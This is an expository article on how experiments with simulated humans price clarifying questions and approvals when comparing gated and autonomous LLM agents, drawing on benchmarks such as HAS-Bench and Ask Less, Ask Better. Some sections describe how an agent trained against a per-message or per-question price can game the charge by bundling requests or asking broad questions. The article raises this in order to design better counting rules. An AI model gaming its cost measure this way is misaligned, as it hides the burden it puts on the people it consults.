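# Pricing clarifying questions and approvals in experiments with simulated humans

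## Why an experiment must put a price on human involvement

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task, for example by searching a website, editing a file or changing a booking. Developers can let an agent work alone from instruction to result, or they can make it stop along the way so that a person can answer a question or approve a step. Most products in use have some stopping points like these. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around language models, treats autonomy as a setting that an operator can adjust for each task and each tool.

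Researchers compare two configurations by running the same base model on the same tasks in each. In the *gated configuration*, the system must or may stop for a human answer or approval before it continues. In the *autonomous configuration*, it has no human contact after the first instruction. Paying people to sit through hundreds of runs is slow and expensive, so many studies use a *simulated human*, usually a second language model with some private information, to answer the questions and grant the approvals. But this leaves out the demand on a real person's time, which is the main reason not to ask about everything in real use. The experimenter therefore has to set a price on that time, and the price chosen can decide which configuration wins.

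### One booking, run twice

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 397 tasks for agents that work with people, illustrates the comparison with an airline reservation. A traveller wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights on the following day. The opening request mentions the day and the low fare but not the cabin.

In the autonomous run, the agent looks up the booking, keeps the original business cabin and writes the change to the airline's database. The run fails both because the cabin is wrong and because nobody authorised the change. In the gated run, the agent asks about the cabin and the flights, learns that the traveller wants economy on two particular flights, shows the itinerary for a check, and asks permission before saving the change. This run passes after three exchanges.

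*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gives a shopping agent an incomplete request, such as "Find me milks & creams", and gives the dietary requirements, package size and price cap only to a simulated shopper. The shopper is told to reveal only what the agent asks about, to give several facts at once if the agent asks for several, and to state no preference where the goal contains none. A program then scores the purchase against the complete goal, including any requirements the agent never learned. Each goal hides 7.1 requirements on average, and agents with no limit on their questions learned only 31.1 percent of them. *MultiVerse* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, similarly hides 268 items across 199 tasks, and its simulator declines to answer questions about anything else.

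So the designer has built in a handicap for the autonomous configuration. Wu and colleagues also had language models review each candidate scenario and instructed them to exclude any that an autonomous agent with the same information, tools and permissions could complete identically. This filter is sensible for a benchmark about collaboration, but it selects for tasks on which the gated configuration should score higher. A higher raw score on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that the human involvement was worth having, which also depends on how large the gain was and how much work the person did for it.

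### Questions, approvals and a person who never tires

A *clarifying question* is a request for information the system lacks. An *approval* is the human's yes-or-no decision on an action the system proposes. A *contact* is any clarifying question or request for approval that reaches the human. In the booking example, "which cabin?" is a clarifying question and "may I commit this change?" is a request for approval. The system would need approval even if the traveller had specified everything at the start, because knowing what someone wants is different from having permission to do it.

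Wu and colleagues tested approvals and clarifying questions separately by running GPT-4.1 with only one of them available at a time, on tasks with protected actions (actions that require a human's authorisation). The model avoided unauthorised protected actions in 100 percent of tasks with approvals alone, and in 51 percent with clarifying questions alone. However, the measure only requires that a matching approval came first, so a careless approval counts as much as a considered one.

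*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face too many prompts click approve reflexively. Past some point, then, another approval request to a real person takes up attention and also weakens the check that the earlier requests provided.

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model one person who oversees several agents, is available only intermittently and answers at most one question per period. If one agent asks something it could have found in old records, it may delay another agent whose question only the person can answer.

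Unlike a real person, a simulated human serves only one agent and is always available, and nothing in the experiment makes the fortieth question more of a burden than the first. If the study scores only the finished task, the agent has no reason to limit its questions and approval requests, and the engineer who tunes it has no reason to make it ask less.

*LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with incomplete instructions, tried something close to telling the agent that the person is busy. Its prompts gave the user one of three personas, ranging from a supervisor to an executive, with more or less encouragement to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a pass rate of 64.9 percent with the supervisor and 56 percent with the executive, but it gained more per question with the executive (0.13 against 0.09 on the study's measure). The description changed how the agent behaved, but the study doesn't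 establish which of the two results is better because it deducts nothing from the pass rate for the executive's time.

### The net score

The deduction has a simple general form:

**net score = task reward − price × human cost**

The *task reward* is the benchmark's own score for the result, before any deduction for human involvement. The *human cost* is the amount of involvement, in whatever unit the experimenter chooses, such as contacts or minutes. The *price* is the task reward (or money) that the experimenter deducts per unit of human cost. The final score is the task reward minus the price times the human cost. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this form, task utility minus a communication cost, and so do Zhang and colleagues, who subtract a price times a measure of the user's attention from the reward.

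A configuration is *competitive* when its net score is at least as high as the other configuration's. The autonomous configuration has no contacts, so its net score is just its task reward. (The person also spends time writing the first instruction, but both configurations receive it, so that cost cancels.) The gated configuration is therefore competitive exactly when

price × human cost ≤ gated task reward − autonomous task reward.

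Suppose, using invented figures, that the autonomous configuration earns an average reward of 0.40 and the gated configuration earns 0.70 with two contacts per task. The same runs can favor either configuration, depending on the price per contact. At 0.10, the gated configuration nets 0.50, more than the autonomous one. At 0.15, it nets 0.40 and the two tie, so 0.15 is the *break-even price*. At 0.20, it nets 0.30, less than the autonomous one.

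The effect of a price per question depends on the reward scale. Dong and colleagues have agents guess an animal for a reward of 1 and diagnose a disease for a reward of 10. In one comparison, they charge 0.05 per question in both tasks, so the reward for a correct answer equals the price of 20 questions in the animal task and 200 in the diagnosis task. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, the same price would make questions effectively free.

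Experiments commonly charge for human involvement in four ways. A fixed penalty deducts the same amount for every contact. A budget limits the number of contacts, per task or on average. A delay cost charges for the time a task waits for the human. An effort weight raises the charge for contacts that give the human more work.

Leaving human involvement out of the score amounts to setting its price at zero. The second term vanishes, and the net score equals the task reward. This is a strong assumption about people. The agent that Dong and colleagues designed estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its final decision, subtracts the price, and asks only if the result is positive. With a price of zero, it would ask any question with even a slight expected benefit.

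In the third run of the airline example, the setting gives the human a larger role. The agent asks three clarifying questions, seeks two checks on its work and makes two requests for authorisation, one of them just to read the booking. This run passes, as did the run with three exchanges, but it takes 50 percent more turns. If the price per exchange is zero, the two runs are equally good, whereas any positive price makes the run with seven exchanges worse.

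Zero is also the price most favourable to the gated configuration. On a fixed set of recorded runs, raising the price can only lower its net score and leaves the autonomous score unchanged. If the gated configuration loses when contacts are free, it therefore loses on those runs at every price. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison using models that are now old, reports such a loss. It ran GPT-4o alone and with a simulated partner who held extra information. In data analysis, GPT-4o scored 0.408 alone and 0.311 with the partner, and it delivered a result less often with the partner. If the gated configuration wins when contacts are free, however, it may still lose at a higher price, so the comparison can't be decided until a price is set.

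### Human involvement beside the score

HAS-Bench is a careful study that measures human involvement but sets no exchange rate for it. Wu and colleagues ran five models, all released in 2024 or 2025, on tasks in six domains. In the "full automation" setting, the agent works autonomously. In the "equal partnership" setting, which is gated, the agent may ask questions, request feedback and seek authorisation from a human simulated by GPT-4.1. Averaged over the models, equal partnership raised the share of tasks completed by 8.4 percentage points.

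Along with the scores, they report the *human intervention rate*, which is the number of steps the human takes divided by the number of steps all participants take. They call it "a descriptive cost/intensity metric", which is a fair description. The results for GPT-4.1 were as follows.

| Domain | Tasks passed, autonomous (%) | Tasks passed, gated (%) | Human share of steps, gated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
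| Research | 13.3 | 66.7 | 19.9 |
| Bargaining | 7.4 | 33.3 | 51.5 |
| Coding | 39.1 | 52.2 | 32.2 |
| Retail | 34.0 | 42.6 | 25.7 |
| Telecom | 2.0 | 9.0 | 32.1 |
| Airline | 16.1 | 9.7 | 24.3 |

Human involvement looks well worth it in the research domain, with a gain of more than 50 points while the human takes a fifth of the steps. It looks much less worthwhile in telecom. In the airline domain, the gated configuration passes fewer tasks, so it is worse on that measure at any price, but its average partial credit rose from 46.4 to 56.9. Whether it is competitive there depends on the choice of task reward, even before human involvement is priced.

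For the other five domains, the reader has to supply the price and multiply it by an amount of human involvement. The human intervention rate doesn't suit this because it is a share, so it falls when the agent does more work of its own. Two human steps give a rate of 20 percent in a run of ten steps, but only 5 percent in a run of forty. Wu and colleagues also track raw counts of human steps, clarification requests and dialogue turns, which are a better starting point. In retail, for instance, the gated configuration gains 8.6 points. If it used four human steps per task (an invented number), it would stay competitive up to a price of 2.15 points per step, and the reader could then judge whether a customer's reply is worth that much.

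The rate of human involvement should be treated with some caution because the paper reports it inconsistently. For GPT-4.1 under equal partnership, the main results give 32.2 percent in coding and 19.9 percent in research. A later comparison of different levels of human authority gives 0.22 and 0.07 for the same setting, although the pass rates are identical. Pricing human involvement from the second pair would give a much lower cost than using the first.

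The other side of the inequality, the gain in tasks passed, also varies with the model that plays the human. Wu and colleagues reran GPT-4.1 on 60 of the tasks with four different models in that role. The gated configuration beat the autonomous one every time, which supports the direction of the effect, but the gain ranged from 11.7 to 25.0 points. If the number of contacts stayed the same, changing only the model that played the human could more than double the break-even price.

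## Deciding what counts as a chargeable contact

The designer has to decide what the human cost in the net score counts. In the HAS-Bench airline booking, the gated agent sent the traveller three messages that needed a reply. These contained four requests, because the first message asked about both the cabin and the flights. The last message asked for permission to save the change, and a designer might leave it out on the grounds that an airline's rules would require that permission anyway. At a price of 0.10 per unit, the human cost of this run is 0.30 if the designer counts messages, 0.40 if they count requests, and 0.20 if they count messages but leave out the last one.

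The unit also affects what developers build. A system tuned against a price will use less of what the unit counts, and may use more of something the unit leaves out.

### Messages and the questions inside them

Messages are the easiest unit to count because the log already separates them. Zhang and colleagues charge by the message, so a message with four questions has the same basic charge as a message with one. This rewards *bundling*, which means saving up questions and sending them together.

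Their agents bundled questions slightly more when messages were scarce. With no limit, 52.5 percent of the agents' optional messages contained more than one question. With a budget of one message per session (one complete conversation about one task), the share rose to 64.1 percent, and the average number of questions per message rose from 1.90 to 2.07. The change is small, but these agents only read about the budget in their prompt. A model trained with a per-message price would have far more opportunity to learn to bundle.

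Bundling works well when the simulated human answers everything at once, as the simulated shopper does. On the shopping tasks, agents limited to one message learned 1.7 hidden requirements per session, compared with 2.1 for agents with no limit.

Bundling questions may not be bad for the person, since three short questions in one message interrupt them only once, although they still have to think of three answers. Charging per message reflects the burden better when the person is busy with something else and the interruption matters most, while charging per question is better when they are already in the chat and the main burden is answering.

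Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, charged for each question. They trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on programming problems with ambiguous, contradictory or truncated descriptions. The training rewarded the model for passing hidden tests while holding its average number of questions per problem to a budget. To enforce the budget, their method, PPO-Lagrangian, adjusts the price per question after each batch of 32 problems. The price rises if the average is over the budget and falls, though never below zero, if the average is under it. They counted questions rather than messages so that the model couldn't meet the budget by packing more questions into each message.

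The simulated human, GPT-4o-mini, has the full problem description, answers the model's questions, and ends each reply with the number of distinct questions it found. It is instructed to count each distinct piece of information requested as one question, so "What is X and what is Y?" counts as two. In one recorded example, the model asks about the order of a list and the treatment of duplicates in a single message, and is charged for two questions.

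Counting question marks would be a poor substitute for this judgment. In another example, the model asks "What is the task?" and then rephrases the question more specifically, so the message has two question marks but counts as one question. Counting question marks would also miss requests such as "please send me your order number", which Zhang and colleagues tell their counting model to include.

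A price per question also has a loophole, because it rewards broad questions. Rajput and Vogelstein's instructions count a request to describe the full behavior of one concept as a single question, however long the answer. When the model asked what the task was, it got the entire missing description for the price of one question. The broad question was the right one there, because the description had broken off mid-sentence. But the same rule would let a model replace five narrow questions with "tell me everything about the output". The study trained no model under a per-message budget, so it doesn't show how much bundling the rule prevented.

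Some designers restrict the conversation so that each message contains one question. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about specifying problems in computational science, instructs the agent to ask one question per turn and allows 11 turns for at most ten planted problems. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hide three to five pieces of information in each coding or database task and require a separate question for each piece. This removes the benefit of bundling questions, although a real colleague would normally answer both parts of a two-part question.

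*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the restriction in the training reward. The model clarifies a research request over a fixed number of turns, so it can ask more questions only by bundling them. A message gets a format score of 1 if it contains one question, 0.5 if it contains two and 0 if it contains more. The content score depends only on the best match between the message and any one of the user's intentions, so covering a second intention does not raise it.

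Even under a strict one-question rule, answers can reveal extra information. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) audited a simulated user that was instructed to give one detail at a time and deflect open-ended questions. A judge model checked 667 of the simulated user's answers to each of two trained assistants. Two or more hidden details appeared in 31 percent of the answers to the assistant trained for a patient user, and in 20 percent of the answers to the one trained for an impatient user. Over 80 percent of the disclosed details came in response to questions that named a topic but not the specific property. A count of questions would treat an answer with three details the same as an answer with one.

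### Turns, replies and human steps

A *dialogue turn* is one round of conversation, whether or not the agent asked for anything. Charging by the turn rewards bundling, as charging by the message does, and also penalises progress reports that need no reply. *π-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, uses turns as an observable measure of interaction cost but warns that they are "not identical to user burden", because some extra turns are useful clarifications. This is a good reason not to treat a high turn count as a fault, but a weaker reason to leave those turns out of a net score, because the task reward already includes their benefit.

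A turn limit can also have no effect. Rajput and Vogelstein set a second budget, an average of four turns per problem, with its own moving price. The batch average never rose above 3.33, so that price stayed at zero throughout training.

The designer can instead count what the human produces. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) reports the number of replies the user gives after the opening request and their total length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Bundling questions into one message does little to shorten the replies, since three answers take more words than one. However, a simulated human's wordiness depends on its prompt, so a designer could halve the token count by telling the simulator to be brief.

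The same study counts only conversations in which the user had to reply at least once. This is reasonable for describing the effort in those conversations, but it would distort a net score. Suppose one system finishes half of 100 tasks without a reply and needs two replies on each of the rest, while another needs at least one reply on every task and averages 1.8. The second system has the lower average over conversations with replies, 1.8 compared with 2, even though it needed 180 replies in total and the first needed 100.

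In settings where the person can also act, a *human step* is one action by the person, such as a click. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 real people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override. On ten set tasks, the person took an average of 1.6 steps and 23.9 seconds. On tasks of the person's own choice, the averages were 0.9 steps and 13.8 seconds. Both are about 15 seconds per step, so the number of steps was a fair proxy for active time in this study. Counting steps leaves out the time people spent watching, and the agent's own steps took another 93.1 seconds on the set tasks and 71.7 seconds on the others.

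Guo and colleagues also count *intervention events*, which are unbroken runs of human steps. If a person takes over and makes ten clicks in a row, the clicks count as ten steps but one event. A price per event would therefore reward a system that hands over the whole job at once.

### Exchanges that the rules require

Company policy often requires customer-service agents to contact the user even when they don't need information, for example to verify the user's identity or get explicit confirmation before changing an order. Zhang and colleagues exempt these exchanges from both the budget and the cost because they want to measure how well an agent chooses its questions, and the agent has no choice about these.

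A classifier, the language model GPT-5.6-Terra, applies the exemption after reading the company's written policy, the recent conversation and the agent's message. It exempts a message only if the policy explicitly requires the agent to have that exchange before it can proceed. For example, a request for an order number is exempt if the policy requires one before a change. Questions about the user's preferences are charged, however useful the answers, and so are questions the agent could have answered by looking something up. A message that mixes required and optional requests is charged as one optional message, so an agent can't avoid the charge for an optional question by attaching it to an identity check.

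Two people labelled 100 messages to test the classifier. It agreed with them 91 percent of the time on average, and they agreed with each other 90 percent of the time, so a classifier could hardly do better under these rules. Every disagreement was about whether to charge for the message. If the 9 percent disagreement rate held across all requests, it would affect about 0.6 of the 6.3 requests in an average session without limits. This matters most if the classifier makes more errors with one configuration than with another. The classifier also counts the questions in each message, but nobody checked those counts against human counts.

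The exemption can leave much of the human's work uncounted. On the telecom tasks, GPT-6-Astra sent 1.62 chargeable messages per session and about 11.74 exempt ones. The telecom policy requires the agent to walk the customer through documented troubleshooting steps, so the classifier exempts requests to check a setting on the phone. As a result, the cost measure counts fewer than two of the more than 13 requests a customer receives per session.

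Whether the exemption is appropriate depends on the comparison. Zhang and colleagues' "no-ask" agent asks no optional questions but still makes the required exchanges, so it isn't autonomous. Because both sides of their comparison include required exchanges, these largely cancel out. They wouldn't in a comparison with an autonomous system, where only one side includes them. And if the experiment is meant to test whether an approval step is worth having, exempting required approvals leaves out the burden that step puts on the user.

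### The recount in "Ask Less, Ask Better"

Zhang and colleagues tested how much their counting choices mattered by recalculating the costs of 91,500 recorded sessions in several ways, without running the agents again. The sessions covered eight models and four customer-service domains. The averages per session were as follows.

| Setting | Optional messages | Single questions in them | Exempt exchanges |
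|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.84 | 5.39 | 3.44 |
| Budget of one message | 0.84 | 1.74 | 3.70 |
| Budget of two messages | 1.45 | 2.85 | 3.65 |
| Budget of three messages | 1.90 | 3.68 | 3.66 |
| Value-of-information gate | 2.91 | 4.56 | 3.67 |

The *value-of-information gate* is their version of Dong and colleagues' rule for when to ask.

They then calculated the percentage of human cost that each intervention saved. The "full measure" charges one unit per optional message, plus surcharges for messages that are hard to read or not worth sending. The last column shows how much more their own question-reviewing method saved than a plain budget of the same size, averaged over the three budgets. In this method, the model checks each proposed question against a memory of the user's earlier answers.

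| What the cost includes | Budget of one (% saved) | Budget of two (% saved) | Budget of three (% saved) | Question review (% saved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 70.4 | 49.0 | 33.2 | 10.9 |
| Single questions | 67.8 | 47.1 | 31.7 | 11.4 |
| Full measure | 73.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 12.7 |
| Full measure plus exempt exchanges | 37.7 | 26.5 | 17.3 | 4.5 |

Counting each question, rather than each message, as a contact barely changes the savings. Charging for otherwise exempt exchanges roughly halves the savings from budgets and cuts the saving from question review by almost two thirds.

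With no limit, the full measure averages 4.42 units per session, and a one-message budget lowers it to about 1.19. Adding one unit for each exempt exchange raises these figures to 7.86 and 4.89. The reduction is still about three units, but it is a much smaller share of the total.

So a percentage saving can seem sensitive to what is counted even when the underlying comparison is fairly stable. The one-message budget lowers the task reward by 7.1 points on a 100-point scale. Dividing this by the units saved gives a break-even price of 2.2 points per unit under the full measure and 2.4 with exempt exchanges included, so the choice between these two settings would be almost the same under either count. The whole total matters, however, in a comparison with an autonomous system that makes no contacts. Raising the human cost from 4.42 to 7.86 units would lower the break-even price of unlimited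 asking by 44 percent, whatever its gain in reward.

Zhang and colleagues compared question review with a plain budget in 96 combinations of model, domain and budget size. Switching between the message count and the full measure changed which one came out lower in seven combinations, and in all seven the difference was indistinguishable from zero under either count. They conclude that the counting method changed the size of the savings but did not robustly reverse the order.

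That conclusion is about question review and plain budgets. For the value-of-information gate, the better choice may depend on the unit. Compared with no limit, the gate sent slightly more messages (2.91 against 2.84), asked 15 percent fewer individual questions, and earned 2.0 fewer points of reward. If the price is per message, having no limit is better at any price, because it earns more and costs slightly less. The same is true under the full measure, where the gate costs 4.2 percent more. But if the price is per question, the gate saves 0.83 questions per session and is the better choice above about 2.4 points per question. The question counts are unaudited, so this reversal is tentative, but it is large enough that a designer shouldn't assume the unit makes no difference.

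The recount also holds the agents' behavior fixed. They worked under limits on messages and might have asked differently under limits on individual questions or on all exchanges.

### A counting rule to fix before the runs

A designer who compares a gated configuration with an autonomous one could adopt the following rule.

1. A contact is any request to the human, after the first instruction, for information, a decision or an action. It needs no question mark. Progress reports don't count.
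2. The price applies to single requests. Two requests are separate if the human could answer one without answering the other.
3. If a reply reveals more hidden details than the message had requests, charge for the number of details. This closes the loophole for broad questions.
4. Exempt a required exchange only if every configuration in the comparison has to make it. Against an autonomous configuration, nothing is exempt.
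5. Average the cost over all tasks, including those with no contact.
6. Log messages and required exchanges separately, so that readers can recalculate the result with another unit.
7. Have two people label a sample of messages from each configuration, and check both the exemptions and the number of requests.

Charging per request rather than per message matters most when the designer trains or tunes the system against the price, because the system can then benefit from learning to bundle several requests into one message. For agents that only read about a limit in their prompt, Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that counting messages would give similar savings in most cases.

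Under this rule, the gated run of the airline booking has four chargeable requests, provided the traveller's replies reveal nothing beyond what the agent asked. The request for permission counts even if the airline's rules require it, because the autonomous run did not ask for permission.

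## Charging a fixed penalty per question

Once the designer has decided what counts as a contact, the simplest penalty is to deduct the same amount, c, for each one. A fixed penalty implies that the agent should ask only if the answer is likely to raise the task reward by more than c, a rule that Dong and colleagues built into their agent.

### When a question is worth its price

The rule comes from comparing two expected scores. Before asking, the agent has a probability for each thing the person might want, and the best it can do is take the action with the highest expected reward. Call that reward V(now). If it asks, each possible answer would change those probabilities and perhaps the best action too. V(after) is the average of the best rewards after each answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. Asking therefore nets V(after) − c, and the agent should ask only if

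**V(after) − V(now) > c**

The left-hand side is the *value of information*. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) proves the same rule for an agent that can consult a critic for a fixed penalty, so the rule isn't specific to asking people.

Suppose the airline agent assigns a 70 percent probability to the traveller wanting economy and 30 percent to business. Booking the right cabin scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0. If the agent books economy without asking, its expected score is 0.70. With a reliable answer, its expected score before the penalty is 1.00. Asking adds 0.30, so the agent should ask whenever the penalty is below 0.30. If the probability of economy were 95 percent, asking would add only 0.05.

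A question is worth less when the answer is unreliable. Without asking, the agent has a 70 percent chance of making the right booking. If it asks and follows a reply that is right 90 percent of the time, the question is worth 0.20. If the reply is right only 70 percent of the time, the question is worth nothing. How carefully a simulated human answers therefore affects the largest penalty at which a question is still worth asking.

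The rule also depends on what the agent could do instead of asking. In many products, a traveller who sees the wrong cabin can tell the agent. Suppose a correction carries the same 0.05 penalty as a question and the mistake does no other harm. Booking economy first then scores 0.985 on average, because the traveller has to correct it only 30 percent of the time, while asking first scores 0.95. If each mistake also incurred a change fee worth 0.20, booking first would average 0.925 and asking first would be better.

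Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent that makes this comparison and tested it on ambiguous factual questions, using Llama-3.1-8B. When they let the simulated user correct wrong answers, their agent needed fewer clarifications in total, counting both questions and corrections, than every other method. The autonomous configuration gets no corrections by definition, so an experiment that compares it with asking credits the questions with some reward that an easy correction could have earned.

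Being unsure, or likely to fail, isn't enough to justify a question. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied when an agent should hand its task to a more capable helper. The helper was a planning program, a stronger model or a second attempt by the same model, never a person. They replayed household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, up to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over and quitting from there. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 percent of cases and quitting was best in 48 percent, because the helper couldn't rescue every episode. Training the same kind of predictor on the payoff from handing over, instead of on failure, cut the average shortfall relative to the best choice from 0.51 to 0.09.

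Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a similar result when they compared their agent with methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty about the user's intent. With GPT-5.4-mini, those methods gave answers about as correct as the agent's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Some of the uncertainty they removed made no difference to the answer.

### Converting prices to points of success

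How much a price matters depends on the score for failure as well as the reward for success. If a wrong cabin scored −1 instead of 0, the question in the airline example would be worth 0.60 instead of 0.30, although it would prevent exactly the same mistakes. Dividing the price by the gap between the two rewards removes this effect:

**points of success = 100 × price ÷ (reward for success − reward for failure)**

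Dividing the penalty by the gap between the scores for success and failure gives how much a contact must raise the chance of success to break even. In ALFWorld, Zhang, Wan and colleagues subtract 0.05 for a handover and score success as +1 and failure as −1. The gap is 2, so a handover must raise the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. On two question-answering benchmarks, they subtract 0.10 for having the model check its own answer, and score a correct answer as +1 and a wrong one as −0.5. The gap is 1.5, so a check must raise the chance of a correct answer by 6.7 points.

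One of their appendices derives the second figure differently. If a check always produced the right answer, its net reward would be 0.90. Continuing with a probability p of failure has an expected reward of 1 − 1.5p, so the check is better when p is above 1/15, or 6.7 percent.

*Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an older example that uses models now long out of date. Its method, ReHAC, trains a model to decide at each step whether the agent or a human should act. The training reward is the task reward minus λ times the number of human steps, where λ is 0.06, 0.08 or 0.10. On factual questions, the task reward is an answer score from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit, so a human step must raise that score by more than λ to increase the training reward.

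The table lists these prices alongside those from Dong and colleagues and from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues. The Nguyen-Hien price comes from a household-planning test in which the reward is the share of the user's preferences that the agent satisfies.

| Study and task | What one charge covers | Price | Reward for success / failure | Points it must buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wan and colleagues, household tasks | Handover | 0.05 | +1 / −1 | 2.5 |
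| Zhang, Wan and colleagues, question answering | Self-check | 0.10 | +1 / −0.5 | 6.7 |
| Feng and colleagues, factual questions | Human step | 0.06 to 0.10 | 1 / 0 | 6 to 10 |
| Dong and colleagues, guessing an animal | Question | 0.01 to 0.20 | 1 / 0 | 1 to 20 |
| Dong and colleagues, diagnosing a disease | Question | 0.01 to 0.20 | 10 / 0 | 0.1 to 2 |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, household planning | Question | 0.0005 | 1 / 0 | 0.05 |

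The largest penalty per question is 400 times the smallest. Some variation is reasonable, since a human step in a research task may take longer than a yes-or-no answer. But it would be hard to justify a penalty worth 20 points of success in an animal game and only 0.05 points in a breakfast-planning task.

The conversion leaves out any other penalties in the score, which can outweigh the fixed one. Zhang, Wan and colleagues also deduct 0.01 for every step in the simulator. In a live test on 300 household tasks, GPT-5.4 took over whenever the agent handed off. Runs that always handed over averaged 14.1 steps, while runs that never did averaged 19.9. This reduced the step penalty by 0.057, slightly more than the 0.05 deducted for the handover. On average, handing over therefore raised the score slightly, even before counting any improvement in the success rate. The 2.5 points alone overstate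 the handover's net penalty.

### A verdict that changes within one paper's prices

Feng and colleagues' results show how much the choice of λ matters. To save money, they ran many of their experiments with GPT-4 in place of the human. They report the following scores, out of 100, at a λ of 0.08.

| Who acts | Factual questions: task reward | Net | Yes-or-no reasoning: task reward | Net | Database queries: task reward | Net |
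|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 22.4 | 22.4 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Simulated human only | 54.8 | 23.9 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 73.0 | 33.7 |
| ReHAC chooses | 46.9 | 31.4 | 66.0 | 61.1 | 62.0 | 60.1 |

The simulated human working alone scores highest of the three on every task before the penalty is applied, but afterward it scores below the agent on two tasks and only slightly above it on the third, factual questions.

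That narrow win holds at only some of the penalties tested in the paper. Dividing the gap between the task reward and the net score by 8 points a step gives about 3.9 steps per factual question for the simulated human. It would therefore net 31.6 at a λ of 0.06, well above the agent's 22.4, but only 16.1 at 0.10. The break-even penalty is 8.4 points per step, between two of the values that Feng and colleagues used. It is 2.6 points for yes-or-no reasoning and 4.1 for database queries, so on those tasks the agent scores higher at every λ in the paper.

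The trained ReHAC model is less sensitive to the size of the penalty. On database queries it used about a quarter of a human step per task and scored nine points higher than the agent alone, so the penalty could reach about 37 points per step before it cancelled the gain. A system that chooses well when to involve a human therefore has a good chance of still outperforming the agent alone, even if the designer sets the penalty badly.

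### What reasons the papers give

Feng and colleagues call λ a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that the experimenter picks, and don't explain the values they picked. They could have related those values to the roughly $10 an hour they paid people who took part in the data collection. If a human step takes a minute (an invented figure), it costs about 17 cents, and a λ of 0.08 then implies that a fully correct answer is worth about $2.08. It is much easier for a reader to judge whether $2.08 is plausible for a given use than whether 0.08 is.

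Dong and colleagues deduct the same amount for each question because this is common practice in decision theory and easy to interpret. This is a fair argument for a linear penalty, but it doesn't justify any particular amount per question, so they try several. They regard research with users as the natural next step.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues say that a failure in their live test lowers the score by as much as a success raises it so that an agent can't score higher by handing over indiscriminately. They don't derive the 0.05 or the 0.10, but they do test 25 combinations of the penalty per intervention and the penalty for failure. In each, they compare deciding when to hand over based on the predicted risk of failure with deciding based on the predicted payoff from each option. In ALFWorld, using predicted payoff did better in all 25. In ScienceWorld, a simulator of school science experiments,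 its advantage shrank from 0.106 with no penalty per intervention to −0.006 with a penalty of 0.20. The conclusion for ALFWorld therefore doesn't depend on the choice of 0.05, but the one for ScienceWorld holds only if the penalty per intervention is fairly small.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set a penalty of only 0.0005 per question to keep their comparison fair. The other methods didn't account for a penalty, so a large one would have put their own agent on a different footing. The value isn't an estimate of how much a question burdens a person. On their factual questions, they varied the penalty and report that their agent had the best net score when it was above 0.8 points per clarification, or above 0.2 points when users could correct the agent. A range is more useful than a single value because readers can check whether their own penalty falls inside it.

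Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, come closest to deriving their penalties from data. Their simulated robot has to find one particular object, such as a laptop, among similar ones, and can ask questions of a guide that knows where it is. The penalty is 0.103 for asking whether a visible object is the right one, 0.162 for asking which room to search, 0.182 for asking what the object looks like, and 0.240 for asking for directions. To set these penalties, they had a language model rate the cues in five collections of human-written navigation text by how much each would reduce uncertainty. They then grouped the cues into the four types and rescaled the ratings.

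Directions carry the largest penalty because they give away the most information, and Zhao and colleagues want to measure how well the robot navigates by itself. An experiment on whether human help is worth having should instead base the penalty on the effort the person puts in. Under Zhao and colleagues' scheme, a more useful answer carries a larger penalty, even if the person could give it in a second.

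This penalty also differs in that it multiplies the score instead of subtracting from it. One request for directions multiplies the score of a successful search by 0.79, while a failed search scores zero however many questions the robot asked. To be worth making, the request must raise the chance of success by 27 percent of its current value, for example from 40 to 51 percent in a hard search or from 70 to 89 percent in an easier one. The table gives no single figure because the required gain in percentage points depends on the starting chance of success.

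### The per-turn penalty in spoken-dialogue research

Researchers were penalizing conversation long before language-model agents, and one early method based the penalties on users' ratings. *PARADISE*, a 1997 framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, asks users how satisfied they were, then uses linear regression to estimate how strongly their satisfaction is associated with task success and with each of what it calls dialogue costs, such as elapsed time. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applied this method to a system called TOOT. Speech recognition, task success and elapsed time contributed most to satisfaction, and the fitted formula accounted for 55 percent of its variation. Although that leaves a lot unexplained, the weight on time was at least based on ratings from people who had used the system.

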